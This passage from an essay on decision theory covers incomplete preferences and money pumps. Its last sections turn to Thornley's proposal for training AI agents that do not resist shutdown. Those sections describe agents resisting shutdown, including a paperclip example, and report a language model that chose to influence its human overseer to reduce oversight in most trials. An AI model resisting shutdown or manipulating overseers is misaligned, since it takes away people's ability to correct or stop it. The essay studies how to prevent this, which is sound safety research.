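Abraham Wald used similar reasoning in statistics in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). He considered rules for making decisions from data when the true state of the world is unknown. Each rule has an expected loss in each possible state. A Bayes solution minimises the average of these losses, weighted by a prior probability for each state. Roughly, Wald's complete class theorem is that for any other rule, some Bayes solution does at least as well in every state. The states correspond to the utility functions in the argument above, and the prior probabilities to the weights.

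Writers on AI safety have cited this theorem as evidence that agents which avoid dominated strategies must maximise expected utility. Thornley objects that it assumes complete and transitive preferences. In Wald's framework, every result has a single number for its loss, so the agent can compare any two results, but it has no probabilities for the states. The theorem therefore cannot show that an agent with incomplete preferences must complete them.

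The argument with several utility functions does allow such gaps, but it shows only that some weights fit the agent's policy. The agent may have chosen the policy without using any weights.

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, makes this distinction for agents without definite probabilities. An agent who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with subjective expected utility, which is calculated from the agent's own probabilities. But according to Kuzmics, the agent still always chooses as if maximising it. This is true even of an agent who uses the minmax rule, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

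With Weatherson's box of red and black marbles, for example, a person who follows the minmax rule would toss a coin to decide which colour to bet $1 on. The toss is worth 50 cents whatever the box contains, while betting on one colour outright might be worth nothing. Someone who thinks the colours equally likely values the toss and either bet at 50 cents, so they could toss the coin too, even though only the first person strictly prefers the toss to betting on red.

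*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) applies the idea to financial markets. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang had earlier shown that investors who dislike unknown probabilities might refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices, which no maximiser of subjective expected utility would do. Their result assumes that investors know the price when they decide. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that this difference in behaviour disappears if investors use limit orders, which specify in advance the prices at which they will buy or sell.

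A limit order is a policy that covers every price that might arise. An observer who sees the whole order has more ways to explain a refusal to trade. For example, the investor might take any price within the range as the best estimate of the asset's value, and so expect to gain nothing by trading at it.

### Drawing a completion once or at every node

An agent with incomplete preferences could act like a maximiser by picking a random completion of its preferences at the start and following it throughout. The contract in *Why Not Subagents?* resembles this, since the two subagents draw their random numbers only once, when they sign. If the agent draws again at each choice node, it can end up worse off.

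Suppose the agent faces the single-souring pump, which offers B for A and then A− for B, and tosses a fair coin to choose between the two functions from the career example. U₁ ranks A first, then A−, then B. U₂ ranks B first, then A, then A−.

| Method | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A− |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, kept throughout | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fresh draw at each node | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

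With a single draw, the agent keeps A if it draws U₁. If it draws U₂, it swaps A for B and refuses A−. With a fresh draw at each choice, it swaps A for B if it first draws U₂, and then swaps B for A− if it next draws U₁. It therefore ends up with A− with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Foresight does not prevent the loss. An agent that draws U₂ at the first node knows that swapping will give it B or A− with equal probability. Under U₂, swapping has an expected utility of (6 + 3.6)/2 = 4.8 and keeping A has a utility of 4, so the agent still swaps.

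Before the first draw, the fresh-draw method has an expected value of 5.35 on U₁ and 4.40 on U₂. Keeping A with probability 3/4 and taking B otherwise would give 5.50 and 4.50. The method is therefore dominated, and no positive weights on U₁ and U₂ can make it best. When the agent ends with A−, no completion of its preferences can explain the two swaps, because every completion ranks A above A−.

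Gustafsson objects that an agent at the second node has no reason to rule out A−. If the agent has made a single draw and adopted the result, U₂, as its preferences, it does have a reason, because it now prefers B to A−. But its preferences are then complete, at least for this problem. If it keeps its original preferences and treats the draw only as a way of choosing, it still has to explain, like the couple with their card, why it should not draw again.

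### The weights behind the couple's choices

Garrabrant's couple rank policies by the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, which violates independence. The argument from undominated policies still applies to them. If both expected utilities are positive, raising one without lowering the other raises the product, so the policy with the highest product is undominated. It must therefore maximise some weighted sum of their utilities.

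If the best policy gives Alice an expected utility of a and Bob one of b, the weights are 1/a and 1/b. If another available policy had a higher sum with these weights, the couple could raise the product by adopting that policy with a small probability, so their original policy would not have been best.

Garrabrant's post *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* gives no utilities and calculates no weights. The next table adds figures to his example, calculated from the illustrative utilities in the discussion of randomised policies.

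| | No chance of California | 80% chance of California |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Atlanta with probability 1/4, otherwise Boston | California, otherwise Atlanta |
| Alice's expected utility | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Bob's expected utility | 0.525 | 0.86 |
| Alice's weight | 1/0.70 = 1.43 | 1/0.68 = 1.47 |
| Bob's weight | 1/0.525 = 1.90 | 1/0.86 = 1.16 |
| Bob's weight divided by Alice's | 1.33 | 0.79 |
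| Weighted value of Atlanta | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| Weighted value of Boston | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Weighted value of California | Not available | 2.05 |

Without California, the two cities tie. A maximiser with these weights would be indifferent between drawing a card, as the couple do, and choosing either city outright. With an 80% chance of California, the maximiser would take the job if Bob got it and otherwise choose Atlanta, again like the couple. The couple's choices in each problem fit some maximiser, but that maximiser gives Bob more weight than Alice in one problem and less in the other.

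Any ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's between about 0.57 and 1.33 fits "California, otherwise Atlanta". A maximiser with a ratio of exactly 4/3 could therefore copy the couple in both problems, but only because it is indifferent between Atlanta and Boston. Unlike the couple, it would never pay to get one city instead of the other.

Another commenter challenged Gillen to name an agent that avoids a money pump through updatelessness, keeps its preferences, and cannot be represented as having changed them. Gillen offered Garrabrant's couple. But the couple fail the last condition if we judge them by one sequence of actions, as Gillen judged the caprice rule. In the California problem, they act exactly like a couple who have adopted the weights in the right-hand column.

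The same is true of the resolute chooser in the $1M/$3M case, who declines the exploiter's first offer and keeps B. We can score her policies by the chance of at least $1M and the chance of $3M. Keeping B gives 1/3 on both, and taking A gives 2/3 and 0. If the first score has a weight of 1, any weight above 1 on the second makes keeping B best. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would also keep B if $3M had more than twice the utility of $1M.

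So acting like a maximiser in one problem does not show that an agent satisfies independence. The sophisticated chooser, who pays the fee, does not act like a maximiser. Keeping B would have left her better off in every state, so paying the fee cannot be her best policy under any utility function that values more money over less.

### Why circular preferences are different

Gillen suggested that updatelessness might remove most of the justification for the other axioms too, including transitivity. An agent with circular preferences that chooses a whole plan at the start would not pay to return to where it began. He admitted that it was unclear how the agent would choose a plan.

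Suppose the coffee drinker in the traditional pump resolves to stop at B and refuse the final swap for A−. Thornley replied to Gillen that such a resolute agent would reliably choose B over A− at the last node, but A− over B if those were its only options from the start. No utility function can represent both choices, because it would have to rank B above A− and A− above B. Thornley added that we have to hold the objects of preference fixed, since otherwise we could treat "B, as planned" as a different outcome from B.

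Gillen answered with his test of a single sequence. Even the coffee drinker passes that test, because a utility function that ranks B highest would lead her to stop at B. She cannot pass the stricter test, because no utility function agrees with all her circular preferences.

The procedure that Gillen described also fails at its first step. Among the outcomes the agent can reach, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to both A and A−. Every policy is therefore dominated, so she has none to pick.

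Gillen also asked why choosing against a preference at one node should count against resolute choice if it prevents a loss. Resolute agents also choose against a preference in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already rewarded those it expected to turn down a small, certain gain. Some people consider this an advantage of resolute choice. This is a defence of the coffee drinker's conduct, but it doesn't provide a utility function that fits her preferences.

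An agent with a gap between B and A− may also keep B in the single-souring pump and take A− when offered only B and A−. It has no preference between them, so neither choice goes against its preferences. For each choice, there is a completion of the agent's preferences that keeps all its strict preferences and makes that choice best.

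## Across many decisions, does the equivalence hold?

The completion that explains an agent's choice in one problem may be wrong for the next. Thornley's case against the equivalence uses patterns that appear only when we compare several choices. In one pattern, an agent always chooses A+ over A, but chooses randomly between A and B and between A+ and B. As with the pizza toppings, no single utility function fits all three choices, because A and A+ would both need the same utility as B.

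Thornley (2025) defines preference by behaviour in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them by chance. On that definition, an agent that chooses like this has incomplete preferences.

### A new completion for each problem

A defender of the equivalence can give up the idea that one utility function explains every choice. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each problem and then maximises one of these two functions:

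| Function | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 2 | 2.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| U₂ | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.1 |

The agent takes A or A+ over B if it has drawn U₁, and B over either if it has drawn U₂. Both functions rank A+ above A, so it always takes A+ over A. The agent has complete preferences whenever it acts, but an observer who saw only these choices could not distinguish it from a caprice agent that tosses coins.

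An agent that draws its completions from one fixed distribution can't reproduce everything the caprice rule permits. Every completion that ranks A above B also ranks A+ above B, so such an agent must choose A+ over B at least as often as it chooses A over B. The caprice rule doesn't require this when the two choices arise in separate problems, so it would let an agent take A over B 70% of the time and A+ over B only 30% of the time. But that would be strange behaviour, and Thornley's case doesn't depend on it.

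### Paying for better odds

Thornley's other pattern is harder to imitate. A caprice agent can refuse to pay to shift probability between A and B, and also refuse to pay to shift it between A and B+.

One utility function cannot produce both refusals. If a maximiser won't pay even a tiny fee to make either A or B more likely than the other, the two must have equal utility. B+ then has more utility than A, so the maximiser would pay some small fee to get B+ more often.

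Drawing a utility function at random for each decision problem does not help. Suppose the agent has an even chance of getting A or B. For a fee that lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.05, it can raise its chance of A, or its chance of B, to 60%.

| Option | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the even chance | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Pay for a 60% chance of A | 1.55 | 1.35 |
| Pay for a 60% chance of B | 1.35 | 1.55 |

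If the agent draws U₁ it pays for A, and if it draws U₂ it pays for B, so it wastes money either way. Before the draw, it has an even chance of A or B, worth 1.45 after the fee on both functions.

A maximiser that gives the two functions equal weight does refuse, because it values A and B equally. To refuse every fee when the options are A and B+, it would have to put a weight of 0.55 on U₁. So some completion fits the refusal in each problem taken alone, as the argument about weighted sums predicts, but we can identify that completion only after seeing the problem.

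The caprice rule permits these refusals without requiring them. Paying for A is better on U₁ and worse on U₂, so the agent has a gap between paying and keeping the even chance. To guarantee the refusal, Thornley adds a separate condition, which is roughly that an agent that lacks a preference between several lotteries prefers not to pay to make some of them more likely. In his example, a shop gives away an ice cream and a wheel decides the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours would not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. He also expects training to encourage this behaviour, since an agent that pays a barista to hand it one of two identical cups of coffee wastes its user's money.

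These examples are most convincing when the customer is indifferent, because a customer with a gap between A and B does worse by one of her standards when she refuses to pay. The condition also applies however small the fee is, so no set of expected utility functions can represent an agent that satisfies it. If the agent has a gap between A and B, some function in the set ranks A above B, and that function assigns higher expected utility to paying a small enough fee for a better chance of A than to refusing.

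### How much the agent knows about later offers

In Thornley's example, an agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then declines B+. The example works against a maximiser that judges each offer separately, but not against Gillen's maximiser, which knows all the offers in advance.

Consider an intermediate case in which the agent, when it gives up A, believes it has only a 90% chance of getting A back and does not expect the offer of B+ at all. A maximiser that later declines B+ must value A at least as much as B+, and therefore more than B, so it would not risk being left with B for no gain. A caprice agent may take that risk, because the swap is worth less than keeping A on U₁ (1.9 compared with 2) but more on U₂ (1.1 compared with 1). If the offer of A comes, the agent can take A back and then decline B+.

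Any doubt about the return offer therefore rules out a single utility function that ranks B+ above B. An agent could still produce the sequence by drawing U₂ for the first swap and U₁ for the later choices, but agents that redraw within a problem can end up with A−. Wentworth's complaint that real agents rarely know which trades will come supports Thornley on this point.

### Filling the gaps by contract

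Wentworth and Lorell make a stronger claim than Gillen, arguing that agents with gaps will tend to complete their preferences by signing contracts or precommitting. Their pizza example shows why the probabilities in such a contract matter. Suppose the pair have a 75% chance of holding mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 25% chance of holding anchovy and being offered pepperoni. These chances are illustrative, but the utilities come from the example.

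| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Lorell's expected utility | Wentworth's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 75% | 25% | 0% | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.50 |
| Wentworth gives up his with probability 1/3 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.75 | 2.00 |

Without a contract, Wentworth vetoes the swap of mushroom for anchovy and Lorell vetoes the swap of anchovy for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, Wentworth loses because he gets too much anchovy. If his promise not to veto takes effect only a third of the time, the anchovy they gain exactly replaces the anchovy they trade away. This turns a 25% chance of mushroom into a 25% chance of pepperoni, which both prefer.

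Once they have drawn the random number, a single utility function fits their trades. If Wentworth's promise applies, that function ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If the promise does not apply, the function can give anchovy and mushroom the same utility and pepperoni a higher one.

One commenter noted that a contract like this can still miss gains. If offers of pepperoni for anchovy come three times as often as offers of anchovy for mushroom, the pair accept only a third of the pepperoni offers to keep the amount of anchovy steady. When they receive one offer of each kind, they usually get stuck at anchovy. But the argument requires only that gaps of this kind leave room for improvement, not that this contract is the best way to fill them.

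The argument also applies to Thornley's own pattern of choices. Suppose an agent has an equal chance of facing a choice between A and B or a choice between A+ and B, and it tosses a fair coin in both. It gets A a quarter of the time, A+ a quarter of the time and B half the time. If it committed to taking B in the first problem and A+ in the second, it would still get B half the time, but it would get A+ the other half and never A. An agent that applied the caprice rule to its policy for both problems therefore could not toss a coin in both. The pattern can persist only if the agent treats the problems separately or does not know how likely each one is.

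### Thornley's replies

Thornley answers that only someone with more foresight than the agent, such as its designer, would have a reason to complete its preferences. He argues that even then, completing them may not help.

He imagines two equally likely pumps, both of which begin with a choice between A and B. In one, taking B leads to an offer of A+. In the other, taking A leads to an offer of B+. The short-sighted agent cannot tell them apart and takes A with probability p. It ends with a dominated result if it takes A in the first pump or B in the second, so the chance of this is

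0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

A designer who precommits the agent to A or to B changes only p, and the chance stays at 0.5. Precommitment also gains nothing on the two utility functions above. If the agent takes A+ or B+ whenever it can, every value of p is worth 1.55 on both.

If the pump that offers A+ has a probability of 0.6, precommitting the agent to B lowers the chance of a dominated result to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, which would also let it avoid dominated results entirely by following the caprice rule.

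Thornley adds that agents with complete preferences can gain from precommitment too. For example, someone who ranks every pizza might commit to trading down to mushroom if many vegetarians are likely to offer something better for it. He concludes that the argument is more about the value of commitment for short-sighted agents than about preference gaps in particular.

The case of two equally likely pumps requires an exact balance that few environments have. A designer who knows which offers are more common can usually find a commitment that helps, but the best one depends on those frequencies. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* observed that a completed ranking of this kind includes the value of each option for future trades, so it changes whenever the agent's expectations about those trades change. Only the original incomplete ranking stays fixed. Over a long series of decisions, such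 an agent would act like a maximiser at each stage without having one lasting utility function.

### Do earlier choices fill the gaps?

Another commenter suggested that a caprice agent still completes its preferences, but lazily, adding a new one each time it chooses between unranked options. Thornley accepted the point, but replied that the preferences would become complete only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of options. That might take a very long time, or never happen. He said he was still working out the details.

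How much an earlier choice restricts a later one depends on whether their results accumulate. If the agent ends a problem with just one of the options, refusing B only prevents it from settling for something worse than B. An agent that chose A over B in one problem can choose B over A in the next, so its preferential gap between A and B is as wide as before.

The restriction is tighter if the agent cares about its total utility over several choices. Suppose it chooses between A and B on Monday and between A+ and B on Tuesday, and adds up the two days' utilities separately for each utility function.

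| Monday | Tuesday | Total on U₁ | Total on U₂ | Does the caprice rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | 4.1 | 2.1 | Yes |
| A | B | 3.0 | 3.0 | No |
| B | A+ | 3.1 | 3.1 | Yes |
| B | B | 2.0 | 4.0 | Yes |

The caprice rule forbids taking A and then B, because taking B and then A+ is better on both utility functions. An agent that takes A on Monday must therefore take A+ on Tuesday, even though it has a preferential gap between A+ and B. If it takes B on Monday, it can take either A+ or B on Tuesday. The more such choices the agent faces, the less it can depart from a single exchange rate between the two functions.

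This effect is usually called "trammelling". Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality compares whole plans, so in this example it rules out "A, then B" before the agent has chosen anything. But it does not turn the gap into a preference for A+ over B, because the agent can still plan to take B on both days. A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that its case against trammelling redefines the word, and so does not address what people usually worry about. The example gives the critic some support, because a plan made at the start prevents the loss by restricting the same choices that a more gradual process would have restricted later.

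### Would an agent want to keep its gaps?

Agents usually have a reason to keep their preferences. If an agent that prefers X to Y came to prefer Y to X, it would later make choices that are worse by its present standards. Thornley admits that this reasoning does not give an agent a reason to keep a gap. If an agent with a gap between X and Y comes to prefer X, it will choose X, and it has no present objection to that choice. It may therefore be indifferent to completing its preferences, which Thornley calls a serious limitation. Wentworth makes a related point that the agents in Thornley's counterexamples are at best indifferent between keeping their gaps and completing their preferences.

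Thornley considered two remedies. One was to train agents to value their current pattern of preferences for its own sake, though he did not want to rely on this. The other was an argument by Tim L. Williamson that filling a gap leads an agent to make other choices that look bad from its present point of view. Thornley was not convinced by the short version of the argument, but had not yet studied the full one.

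His later condition on costly shifts does supply such choices. An agent that filled its gap in favour of A would afterwards pay for a better chance of A. It now prefers not to pay, so if it expects such offers, it has a reason to keep the gap. This reason depends on the condition, which an agent with several expected utility functions does not satisfy.

### Why lasting gaps matter for shutdown

The dispute matters because Thornley's plan for AI agents that do not resist shutdown depends on gaps that last. If an agent's preferences are complete and it is indifferent between a short trajectory (a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown) and a long one, slightly improving the long one makes the agent prefer it. The agent may then resist shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, which he calls POST. Such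 an agent has a gap between trajectories of different lengths that no improvement can close.

POST, the condition on costly shifts, and some other conditions that he expects capable agents to satisfy together imply that the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between trajectory lengths. His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips because its training failed.

| Option | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
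|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it always allows shutdown. If it filled the gaps in its preferences by counting a paperclip as equally good in a short life or a long one, it would resist shutdown too.

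Thornley extends the condition so that the agent can also weigh a loss at one length against a gain at another. Roughly, the agent adds up its expected utilities at each length and ignores how likely each length is. In the example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. He says that such an agent has complete preferences once deployed, because every realistic option leaves some chance of every length. The gaps in its preferences between trajectories then no longer lead it to choose at random. It acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when shutdown comes.

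With its actual beliefs, though, the agent does not maximise expected utility, because its preferences violate independence. To show the violation, let C be a lottery that gives no paperclips and an even chance of early or late shutdown. The next table gives each option's score after it is mixed in equal parts with C.

| Lottery | Expected paperclips if early | Expected paperclips if late | Score |
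|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Even chance of Allow or C | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Even chance of Resist or C | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

The agent prefers Allow to Resist, but prefers Resist to Allow when each comes with an even chance of C. This full reversal violates even the weak version of independence. It happens because the chance of C makes a late shutdown evidence about what happened earlier. If the agent plans to resist, a late shutdown probably means that it avoided C and made paperclips.

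Thornley assumes only a restricted version of independence for these agents, which covers lotteries with the same chances of each length. He also discusses a similar case, where the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power, and expects such cases to cause little trouble in practice. The reversal is still awkward for his defence of lasting gaps, which relies on resolute choice to protect the agent from money pumps. If a chance event decides whether the agent gets C or a choice between allowing and resisting shutdown, the best plan by the agent's own standard is to resist. A fully resolute agent would carry out that plan. An agent that keeps to plans only where it has no contrary preference would allow shutdown, but the Independence Money Pump could exploit it.

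### Training agents to choose by chance

In 2024, Thornley and his co-authors trained simple agents of this kind on a single small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, trained neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. The agent moves around the grid collecting coins until it runs out of time, and it can press a button that delays shutdown.

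The training method gives the agent less reward for repeating a trajectory length. The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier choices. For a coin of value c on attempt i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier attempts on which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected at the chosen length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that collects everything it can on its second attempt gets a reward of about 0.95 if it repeats its first length and 1.05 if it switches. Since the agent cannot remember what it did before, its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as it can.

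Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They used 976 grids for training and 200 for testing, including rotated and reflected versions. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 new ones with higher coin values. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent chooses between lengths, and is 1 for an even split between two. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose.

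| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO | New method | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C | New method | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | New method | 1.000 | 0.966 |

With the ordinary reward, the grid agents scored higher for usefulness on the training grids but lower on the test grids. The researchers suggest that choosing by chance may reduce overfitting.

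In the language-model test, pressing the button always led to a more valuable coin. The model trained with the ordinary reward pressed it in all 1,000 cases. The model trained with the new method pressed it 436 times and left it alone, taking the other coin, 564 times. These counts are consistent with a gap in the model's preferences, since an indifferent agent would have switched to the better coin as soon as it was worth slightly more, but they are also consistent with an agent that drew a new completion for each prompt. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to let the model give something up to change its chances of each length. Cullen and colleagues leave tests in environments with chance events to future work.

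A smaller test of resistance used 100 prompts in which the model could influence a human overseer. Reducing oversight gave a higher expected reward, while keeping oversight gave a higher reward for a given trajectory length. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the model trained with the new method did so 47% of the time. That is a large drop, but the rate should have been close to zero if the model never gave up reward at a given length to shift probability between lengths. A rate near one half suggests that the model learned to choose at random but did not learn to refuse such shifts.

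Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method reduces performance too much. In his example, a game lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, enough time for the agent to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent does so only half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers. The measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares the agent's performance only with what was possible at the length it chose.

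Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness in the everyday sense is closer to the total number of coins. Thornley argues that the agents he proposes can still pursue long-term goals. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Adding the results for a short run and a long run gives $1 + $1 = $2 for taking the money now and $0 + $3 = $3 for investing, so the agent invests. But it will not spend anything to stay running longer, even when its user would want it to. Thorstad doubts that this loss is worth accepting, because he thinks existing arguments have not shown that agents would resist a clear request to shut down when their actions threatened a catastrophe.
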